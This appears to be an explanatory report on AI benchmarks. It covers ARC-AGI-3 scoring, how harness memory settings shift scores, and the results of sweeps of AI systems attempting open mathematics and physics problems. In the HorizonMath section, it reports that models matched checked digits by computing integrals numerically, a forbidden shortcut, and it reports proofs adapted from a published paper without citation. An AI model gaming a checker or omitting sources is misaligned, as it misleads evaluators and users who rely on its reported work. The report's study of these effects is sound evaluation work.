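The definition is inconsistent in two places. If the system completed the invented level in 16 actions, the ratio would be 1.5. The formula caps this at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives 132%. But the text of the technical report puts the maximum for a level at 115%, as does ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The difference can affect a game's score only when very efficient levels make up for weaker ones, because the total for a game can't exceed 100%. The report also sets *n* at 5, although its design rules require at least six levels and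 the public games have between six and ten.

An earlier version of the score used the second-best player as the baseline and capped each level at 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules after finding a level where an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route. Under the old baseline, the system that took 40 actions in the example would have scored (21/40)², or about 28%.

RHAE counts only actions that affect the game. Reasoning steps and calls to other programs don't count, so a system may reason for any length of time before each move. This fits Chollet's definition, in which experience is the scarce resource, but it means that a high score doesn't show that the system was quick or cheap to run. Other tests limit experience differently. In one of the text games in DiG-bench, another collection with hidden rules, the player loses one of a few lives for each wrong answer to a quiz.

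### Altered tasks and generated tasks

Testers can also start from a familiar task and change it. Chollet suggested training a system on one video game, then measuring how much practice it needed to learn related games that its developers had not seen. For example, a system trained on the battle game *Dota 2* could move on to *League of Legends*. *PotARCin* (2026) takes a related approach with ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, testing whether a system that has inferred a rule can reuse it in closely related applications. A system that does well on the original task and badly on the variant has probably learned something narrower than the rule. But a system that does well on both may have taken only a small step beyond the familiar task.

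A program can generate new tasks instead, as in some video-game benchmarks that produce their levels at random. This takes little effort, and the tester can replace the whole set as soon as it leaks. But developers who know the generator can also use it to produce unlimited practice material. Every level may then have new details but pose the same kind of problem. As a remedy, Chollet proposed a program that keeps learning to set harder and stranger tasks and draws new material from an outside source, such as the real world.

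ARC-AGI's handmade tasks can vary more than tasks from a simple generator, but they take far more work to make, which is one reason there are only 135 games.

### What secrecy can't rule out

As long as the private games stay secret, no system can have memorised their solutions, and the random-play tests make a lucky win very unlikely after the opening level. But these controls don't show that skill at the games carries over to anything else, which Chollet listed as a weakness of the first version in 2019. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize notes that even the newest games have fixed, predictable rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

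Keeping a game secret also doesn't guarantee that it is unlike anything in the training data. The designers would have to search that data to check, and AI companies rarely publish it. The public games show that even careful designers can miss resemblances. Liu and colleagues examined records of AI agents playing these games and found that one agent had compared a game to peg solitaire and another had interpreted a game in terms of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours.

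People also compare the games with things they already know. Liu and colleagues found such comparisons in 26% of 144 successful human runs and 22% of 119 successful AI runs. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it and found that it wasn't. An analogy like this differs from a memorised answer because the player still has to test it, but a good analogy leaves the player less to discover.

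RHAE does not adjust for this. It counts actions within the game, so a system that has practised on a million similar games gets the same credit for a solution as one that has seen none. The foundation tries to keep systems prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3 off its official leaderboard by testing general-purpose models without special harnesses. It can check what software surrounds a model during the test, but it has to rely on the company's account of what went into the training.

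## ARC-AGI scores and what changes them

The best AI systems' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to almost 100% in about six months. Part of the rise came from better models and part from a change of harness, and many published comparisons don't separate the two effects.

### Scores from March to December 2026

When the games came out in March, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still at 0.43% and 0.18%. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and finished five public games that no model had beaten. The score may understate what it could do, because ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was time to test only one reasoning setting, which was not the highest.

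From September, the foundation gave models two ARC-AGI-3 scores, one with its standard harness and one with a harness that uses the model developer's memory features.

| Model | Date listed | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
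| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per entry and doesn't name the harness. The standard-harness scores for the last three models are less reliable because they come from a news report, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), on the results that the foundation released on 4 December. Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% probably belongs in the last column, since it is far above the model's standard-harness score.

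If Faisal's figures are right, the harness changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by 2 with the memory features. The 2-point gap means little. A score of 100% requires finishing every level of every game, but by the rule of three, even a perfect record on the 55 hidden games is compatible with failing up to about 5% of similar games. ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best systems, since ten entries on the foundation's list all score 98.5%.

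The foundation also runs competitions in which entries must run offline on limited hardware, so they can't call a commercial model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private puzzles for 2026, the last year of that contest. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The best entry in 2025 had scored 24%. Luck can't explain a rise of 67 points, and three other teams also passed 85%. Luck probably did help the top score, though, because the best of many entries tends to be a lucky one. Faisal counts 98,208 entries across the two 2026 contests, against the 15,154 that ARC Prize reported for 2025. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, the best entry reached 72.56%, which left the $700,000 grand prize unclaimed.

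### What the standard harness discards

GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had just proved the cycle double cover conjecture. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributes much of the failure to how the harness handled memory.

1. The model receives the current grid, reasons privately about it, and replies with an action and a brief note.
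2. The harness plays the action. It keeps the action and the note but throws away the private reasoning.
3. On the next turn the model sees the new grid and the record of earlier moves and notes. It has to work out again what the objects are and what it had been planning.
4. When the record grows past 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters can hold at most about 42 grids. Claude Opus 4.7 took 37 actions to finish the first level of one game. A model could therefore lose the record of its early experiments during the second level, when it should be building on them.

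OpenAI reran the games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. GPT-5.6 also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the settings, so it isn't clear which mattered more. It also estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%, still higher than GPT-5.6.

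In September the foundation adopted a second official harness along these lines, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes it as preserving the model's reasoning state and compacting long conversations, whereas the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

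| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
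| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, the model did better with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort with the standard harness. It was also cheaper at every setting. For the 167 combinations of game and setting that the model solved both ways, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and took less than a third of the time.

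The gain of more than 60 points in the bottom row is odd, because an adapter that preserves private reasoning should have little to preserve if the model does none. Compaction, or simply a fuller record of the game, may account for most of the gain. Surprisingly, the model also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort under the standard harness. Perhaps it put more of its thinking into the notes, which that harness keeps, but the foundation offers no explanation.

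### Harnesses built by outsiders

Some independent developers had reached nearly 100% on the public games before GPT-6 Astra appeared. July entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* include baseline1, with 99.0% at a cost of $400, Retrodict, with 99.9% for $654, and Tycho, with 100% for $2,986.

In baseline1, the agent writes and verifies a Python program that imitates the game, then plans its moves inside it. Retrodict saves every frame and requires any proposed rule to reproduce what has already happened before the agent may use a move on it. Both designs move trial and error from the game to the agent's own records, where it doesn't lower the agent's RHAE, the action-efficiency score.

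These results are weaker evidence than the official ones. The developers reported the scores themselves, and the foundation says it can't vouch for them. The 25 games had been public since March, so a developer could watch an agent fail at one, adjust the harness and try again. The private games are also harder than the public ones. Tools alone aren't enough for a high score. In May, the foundation adapted a general agent called OpenClaw and gave it memory and the ability to run code, and the agent scored 5.2%.

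### Equal conditions or each model at its best

When OpenAI published its higher score in July, the ARC Prize Foundation replied that official results use one standard set-up, with no company-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. The Decoder reports that the dispute was also about whether the foundation had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked some features. The foundation later also defended the standard set-up on the grounds that it supplies all the information needed to win, which the foundation believes should be enough for a future artificial general intelligence.

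OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and that its customers use them with that reasoning available. If so, a test that deletes the reasoning measures how well a model performs under conditions that are rare in practice. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but anyone can check the mechanism it described, and the foundation's own runs with GPT-6 Astra later showed an effect in the same direction on games that OpenAI could not see.

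The two sides disagree about whether memory belongs to the model or to its surroundings. Testing every model in the same harness doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because a model that writes good notes loses less when the harness deletes everything else. The reversal between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example. But if every company chose its own test conditions, some would tune the harness to the games, and the score would measure the engineers' work as well as the model's. The Provider Adapter largely avoids this problem because it contains general memory features and no advice about the games.

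The adapter score is the relevant one for judging whether AI systems can learn an unfamiliar game at all, and July's 7.8% was weak evidence that they couldn't. The standard score is more useful for judging how well a model selects what to remember.

Comparing one model's adapter score with another's standard score is indefensible, yet many reports set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against GPT-5.6's 7.8% with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and notes that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison without the caveat. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 55 points in two months. The adapter added another 37. That split depends on changing the model first. GPT-5.6 has no adapter score on the hidden games, so nobody knows how the 92 points would divide if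 the adapter were added first.

### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who completed the level. The foundation had expected people to keep their advantage in action efficiency, because it thought that even an AI system that won a game might need far more exploration than a person would.

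Its notes give some idea of how. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra had invented a compact shorthand for each game. One line recorded which cells to click to lengthen or rotate a piece, and another listed a planned sequence of extensions and retractions. In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game with guards. The first found routes, the second handled combat, the third handled moving patrols, and the fourth compared the model's predictions with what happened.

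The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and the foundation says the PRO-LONG results describe the model and its tools together. The adapter comparison is fairer, but RHAE doesn't count the thinking between moves. At maximum effort, the adapter run cost about $315 per game. Testers received about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, although fewer than half of their attempts on the public games reached the end. GPT-6 Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, which is the quantity that matters under Chollet's definition, but it cost considerably more.

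### Familiar puzzles and unintended rules

A high score is evidence of novel problem solving only if the system worked out the rule instead of recognising it or finding a substitute. There are several reasons to doubt that high scores on the grid puzzles meet this condition, including Gemini 3's unprompted use of the benchmark's colour code. Chollet and colleagues treat such familiarity as a new form of contamination, which can help a model even when every test task is secret.

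Results from very small models support the same conclusion. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than a commercial language model has. It scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. If a model that small can solve about a third of the puzzles, specialised training without broad ability must be enough for part of the benchmark. The result does not show how large models solve the puzzles.

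The foundation's table also shows that skill at the puzzles only loosely predicts skill at the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The table doesn't name the harnesses, so different ones may explain some of the gap. Even so, the models' similar puzzle scores would have suggested much closer game scores, because both tests come from the same designers and rest on the same Core Knowledge.

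A model can also produce a correct grid using the wrong rule, and a scorer who sees only the grid can't detect this. Suppose a puzzle requires deleting the smaller of two objects, which in every example also happens to have the higher colour number. A model that reads the grid as digits could delete the object with the higher number and still be correct, as long as the same coincidence holds in the test grid.

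In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), Melanie Mitchell's research group tested models on ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles grouped by the idea they test, such as the difference between inside and outside. The researchers asked models for the rule in words as well as the output grid, and judged whether the rule expressed the intended idea. When the models received the grids as text, some matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on surface features more often than people's did and captured the intended idea much less often. When the models received images, their accuracy fell sharply. A substantial share of their stated rules were still right, but the models failed to apply them correctly.

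So accuracy alone can overestimate a model's grasp of the idea in one format and underestimate it in another. The study is limited because the rule a model writes down may not be the one that produced its answer, and because the models it tested date from 2025, well before those that now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. But the newer scores don't show whether a model grasps the idea behind a puzzle either, because they record only whether the grid was correct.

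### What 160 replays showed

The games leave a better record, since the foundation can replay every move beside the model's reasoning. Before the argument over harnesses, its staff reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure ARC Prize found was that a model saw what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 noticed by the fourth step that one key turned a bucket, and by the sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two into a plan to turn the bucket and reproduce the target pattern. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. In ls20, the player has to match a carried symbol to a target, but GPT-5.5 treated it as a version of *Breakout*, in which a bat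 and ball knock down bricks, and wasted moves as a result.

Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while working from a false hypothesis that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the error, but the second required pushing and matching shapes. Opus 4.7 kept clicking targets, never recovered, and scored 2.04% for the game.

When the models failed, Opus 4.7 tended to have settled on a wrong theory early and acted on it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to have mentioned the right idea and then abandoned it. In ar25, for instance, GPT-5.5 described the mirrored movement correctly, then went on to consider *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and the Tower of Hanoi.

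The harness may explain some of this. A model that loses its reasoning after every move would probably keep reopening questions it had already settled, as GPT-5.5 did. The foundation also had to take GPT-5.5's explanations from a separate analysis mode, because the scored runs returned none, and the model may have reasoned differently in that mode. Memory loss is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7's mistake in ka59, where it held on to a theory too firmly.

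The ka59 run suggests why it is harder to get a high score with a shortcut on the games than on the puzzles. A grid puzzle ends when the answer matches. In a game, a false theory that happens to win one level must also work on later levels, which add new mechanics and count more toward the score. A system that finishes nearly all the levels in fewer moves than people probably understands most of the rules, at least well enough to predict what its actions will do. No one has tested this directly by making a similar comparison of GPT-6 Astra's runs with written strategies, though it did write rules in its notes and then use them.

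### What closed games leave out

Even a system that has worked out every rule for itself has done so in an artificial setting. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One careful observation can therefore establish what a key does, and a program that reproduces every frame so far is likely to predict the next one. The outside harnesses that reached nearly 100% depend on this. Their approach would be much harder to apply where results vary by chance, important causes are hidden, or someone else is changing the situation at the same time.

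The games are also closed, in that each has a winning condition that the designers chose and that testers have confirmed people can reach. The player has to discover the goal but doesn't have to decide whether it is worth pursuing, whether it can be reached, or when to give up and try another.

The foundation has argued that its games still resemble real work. An agent at a company will meet unfamiliar websites, internal tools and forms, and the foundation expects it to fail on them in the same ways it saw agents fail in the game replays. The comparison is reasonable for work with software, much of which behaves predictably, but less persuasive for work whose goals are vague or whose results take months to appear. The foundation has not published a study of whether game scores predict success at either kind of work.

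ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of artificial general intelligence. The foundation says that the present games are tightly bounded in scope and format, that their mechanics and goals are deterministic and closed-ended, and that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It plans to release the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. That version will address what Faisal says the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones.

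## Open problems attempted with every failure counted

Since late 2025, several research groups have given AI systems a known set of real research problems and reported the result for every problem. The successes are useful to somebody, like those in a discovery record, and can be compared with the total number of problems attempted, as in a controlled benchmark. Success rates range from below 1% to 98%, mostly because the groups chose their problems differently, though budgets and standards of checking also matter.

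### Google's run over 700 Erdős problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities ran Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's website then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the count at every stage.

| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| The website listed the problem as open | 700 |
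| Aletheia's own verifier judged the answer potentially correct | 212 |
| Mathematicians could reach a clear verdict on the answer | 200 |
| The argument was technically correct | 63 |
| The argument also addressed the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Nobody found an earlier solution | 5 |

Of the 200 answers with a clear verdict, 137 contained fundamental errors that the verifier had missed. Another 50 correctly answered a question other than the intended one. Often Aletheia had used a valid but unintended meaning of a technical term. In other cases the website, or Erdős himself, had left something out, which made the problem too easy.

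For five of the eight problems with earlier solutions, Aletheia pointed to the published answer. For the other three, including Problem 397 from the Chinese team selection test, it wrote its own proof, and the mathematicians later found an older one. The team read the logs and saw no sign that Aletheia had copied the published solutions, but a model can also absorb a solution during training and reproduce it without attribution, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

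Five new solutions out of 700 is a rate of 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 1.7%. Only two of the five settled a whole problem, and one of those followed immediately from published results. The team's experts thought none of the five would make a research paper on its own. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as people searched the literature, so five is best read as an upper limit on what these answers added. But the team had too few experts to check the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, and some may have been right.

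The 13 problems the team addressed are 1.9% of the 700. Jiang and colleagues warn against calling this a proof-success rate, because it combines new proofs with literature searches and nobody had established independently that all 700 problems were open. For comparison, Tao's January estimate from Ivanisvili and Seven's database was one or two percent. Google's result is within that range if literature finds count, and slightly below it if only new solutions do.

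### Thousands of questions from research papers

Many research papers end with questions that their authors could not answer. A group at Charles University in Prague used such questions as problems for Bolzano, an open-source system (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, *Bolzano*, 2026). Language models extracted open questions from four collections of papers, searched for existing answers and dropped any they found answered. Bolzano then worked on each remaining question in rounds, in which one agent tried to write a proof, a second criticised it and updated a shared set of notes, and a third summarised the progress. The agents had no web search, could not run code and received no human hints about particular problems.

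| Source of the questions | Questions | Model and rounds | Promising answers | Counted as solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New preprints in combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | GPT-5.5, 4 rounds | 250 | 90 | 5.6% |
| Papers accepted at the STOC 2026 conference | 420 | GPT-5.5, 4 rounds | 41 | 4 | 1.0% |
| Earlier papers from three theory conferences | 900 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 rounds | 57 | 40 | 4.4% |
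| Papers linked to a combinatorics workshop | 880 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 rounds | 137 | 80 | 9.1% |
| All | 3,800 | | 485 | 214 | 5.6% |

The rate for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is low mostly because the group counted solutions more strictly there. It included only four answers, which it had checked carefully and the source papers' authors had confirmed, though for two of them the authors reviewed only the main idea. The other three rates are estimates based partly on a language model's judgement. In the collection of new preprints, the group estimated that 36% of the promising answers were solutions. If the same share of the 41 promising STOC answers were solutions, there would be about 15, or 3.6% of the questions.

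Nobody systematically reviewed the other 3,315 answers, and the same question may appear in more than one collection. Zámečník and colleagues give no cost per problem. The total of 214 therefore roughly indicates that AI could answer a few percent of such questions, and only the four confirmed answers are reliable.

One of the four concerns polynomials of degree four that curve upwards everywhere, like a bowl. Bolzano constructed one in two variables, with rational coefficients, that is zero or less at exactly one point, and at least one of that point's coordinates is irrational. A problem of this type can therefore have a solution that fractions cannot express exactly.

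Other sweeps accepted only formal proofs. Formal Conjectures, an open-source library maintained by Google DeepMind, contains many open problems stated in Lean. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in the library and settled nine, or 2.5%. Some of the nine were parts or variants of the same problem, and the run unambiguously resolved only four numbered problems. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) later tried 236 statements from the library that they had selected as open. Their harness, also called h1, settled eight with GPT-5.6 Sol, or 3.4%. It also produced a short disproof of the library's version of the Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture itself has been proven, and the disproof did not count as a solution because it relied on a hypothesis missing from the Lean statement.

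### Sixty-eight conjectures chosen in advance

These sweeps took whatever problems were on a list, many of them neglected. Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark because its problems vary so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. So for FrontierMath Erdős he picked the open problems that seemed hardest and most interesting. In August 2026 he chose 68 conjectures, covering 65 numbered problems, from the 652 still open. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

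Every model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access, but they had Lean, other mathematical software and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. An attempt succeeded if the model proved the conjecture or its negation in Lean and a separate program accepted the proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

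Two out of 68 is 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10%. For the other four models, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4.4%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the conjectures are not fully independent. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and a single new idea might settle several at once.

One of the two successes was problem 74, about colouring the points of a graph so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. A graph that needs only two colours is called bipartite. Erdős and two colleagues asked about infinite graphs that are nearly bipartite, meaning that any *n* of their points form a bipartite graph once a few edges are deleted. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of deletions allowed grew with *n*. GPT-6 Astra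 proved that if this number grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice.

The other was problem 126, which starts with *n* whole numbers and adds them in pairs. The model proved Erdős's conjecture that the number of different primes dividing these sums grows faster than the logarithm of *n*.

OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the harness calculated costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost $545 to $572. The model also settled problem 1 during this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because its true cost, $405, was over the limit. With a $500 limit, the score would have been three out of 68, or 4.4%.

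The Lean requirement may also make the score understate mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument and still run out of money while formalising it, especially if the argument relies on standard results that Lean's library does not yet contain.

### Answers that a program can check

The answer to some open problems is an object that is hard to find but easy to test, so a program can check it without a proof. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. AI agents compiled a long list from the research literature, and human experts cut it down. The 113 problems include ten solved ones, to show how models do when an answer is known to exist.

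In one task, the model must find an exact formula for an integral that appeared without one in a 2024 paper. The prompt shows only the first few digits of the integral's value, and a program checks the model's formula against the true value to 20 digits. Other tasks require an arrangement better than the best published one, or an object that nobody has found.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, solved 13 of the 113 problems in one attempt each. The overall rate of 11.5% is misleading because seven of those 13 problems had already been solved. The model solved six of the 103 unsolved problems, or 5.8%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 12%. Domain experts verified all six solutions. None of the six problems was in the hardest tier, where a solution would count as a major breakthrough.

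The rules of the test had a large effect on the results. A model could match the digits without finding a formula, for example by computing the integral numerically inside its answer, so another language model screened the answers for forbidden methods. Of the answers that had passed the numerical test, the screening model rejected 16 from GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting. The same model in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, had 50 such rejections and ten accepted solutions. Without the screening, the Codex version would have led 60 to 29.

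Even the accepted formulas are strong conjectures until somebody proves them, because agreement to 20 digits isn't a proof. Failures are also ambiguous. One task is to find three 10-by-10 Latin squares (grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column) such that overlaying any two gives every possible pair of symbols. Nobody knows whether three such squares exist, and if they don't, every system will fail this task however capable it is.

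### Unpublished problems with known answers

A test can rule out impossible problems by using ones that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) did this in its first round with a fixed list of ten questions, whose answers stayed encrypted for a short time. Anyone could take part and nobody had to report failed attempts, so the round had no reliable count of attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that some of its submissions were the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement, and that the process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

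The organisers ran the systems themselves in the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They asked mathematicians for results whose proofs took at most eight pages and required a nonstandard insight, and discarded two candidates that turned out to follow from published work. Several leading models then failed to solve any of the ten remaining problems within 30 minutes. Four AI systems got one attempt at each problem, with 24 hours for the whole set and no limit on spending. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 resulting proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or had only errors that a specialist could fix without further review.

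Across all four systems, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. This combined figure overstates what any one system could do. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, put the best system at six or seven. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that a harness built by academics in Switzerland and Denmark solved six of nine problems. The tenth run failed after repeated timeouts, and the developers excluded it as uninformative about the harness's mathematical ability. A user would probably count it as a failure, which would lower the success rate from 67% to 60%.

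The referees' comments show that the problems tested different abilities. Richard Schwartz contributed Problem 2, a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had published in 2025. He thought a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that somebody who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof, and two of them never cited the paper. Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed equation, had taken its three contributors four to five weeks to solve. One system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees.

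The time people needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to what the systems could do. Larry Guth estimated that he spent about two weeks on problem 4, using a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it.

The third round used ten new problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine and GPT-6 Astra seven, while the other three systems solved four, three and none. Seven successes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93% for the success rate, so the gap between nine and seven could easily be due to chance.

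### Fifty physics calculations

The highest success rate comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) asked experts for problems with a known but unpublished answer that nobody could easily guess. The experts supplied 50, and the organisers did not discard problems that AI could solve. Each agent ran once on each problem, usually with an eight-hour limit, and the organisers compared its final numbers with the expert's. GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness got 49 right, or 98%, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. The 95% interval runs from about 89% to nearly 100%.

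Many contributors started from a calculation in one of their own recent papers and changed the conditions. One problem is to find the Page time, when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops rising, in a particular four-dimensional model. The expected solution has four steps.

1. Find a 2020 paper that solves a similar problem in five dimensions.
2. Adapt its equations to four dimensions.
3. Write a program to solve the new equations, taking care at the end points, where they become singular.
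4. Read off the answer.

This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern AI agents, the few other experts with the right background would have needed several days. Two weaker systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them and got the wrong answer.

The organisers at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. When the experts checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers agreed with the corrected versions. The one problem it failed, which none of the five agents solved, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

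When the organisers turned off web search, GPT-6 Astra still got 46 right. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised much of it. Some contributors had used AI tools while working out their answers, which could have leaked a few of the answers. But a leak would have to affect most of the problems to explain a score this high, and the weaker systems solved only 21 to 34 problems even with web search.

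### What more attempts and more money buy

The results so far mostly come from one attempt per problem. Testers often report pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If independent attempts at a problem each succeed with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

When *p* is one third, three attempts give about a 70% chance of at least one success. Extra attempts add little when *p* is close to zero or one, so their value depends on how *p* varies between problems.

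Adamczewski and Bloom also made less controlled attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the harness. Across all its attempts, including the benchmark run, the model settled five of the 68 conjectures.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Problem 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Problem 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
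| Problem 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 | – |

The table contains 14 successes in 192 attempts, or 7.3%. The successes fell on only five conjectures, and ten of the 14 were on two of them. If every attempt had had the same 7.3% chance, the successes would probably have been spread over about 13 conjectures. The model could solve a couple of these problems reliably and a few more some of the time, but it never solved most of them, despite repeated attempts.

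Problem 1 was the most striking of the later successes. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two have this property, and their largest member doubles with each number added. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest member of any such set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

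The number of solutions also depends on the budget for each attempt. The six solutions to problem 74 cost $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. A limit of $100 would have allowed two of them, $200 four and $300 all six, assuming the model worked the same way under each limit.

Further solutions were more expensive. The benchmark run, with each attempt capped at $300, cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 for five solutions, or at least $44,000 each. Some of the extra money paid for solving the same problems again, which made the results more informative but did not increase the number of problems solved.

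Moalla and colleagues tested whether it is better to extend one attempt or start several. In h1, the model edits a Lean file and receives the errors after each change. If the checker rejects the finished proof, the harness summarises the findings so far and prompts the model to continue. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five previously open Erdős problems, one long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Three shorter attempts cost $202 to reach at least the same success rate. Repeated attempts reached higher success rates at larger budgets, so neither approach was always better.

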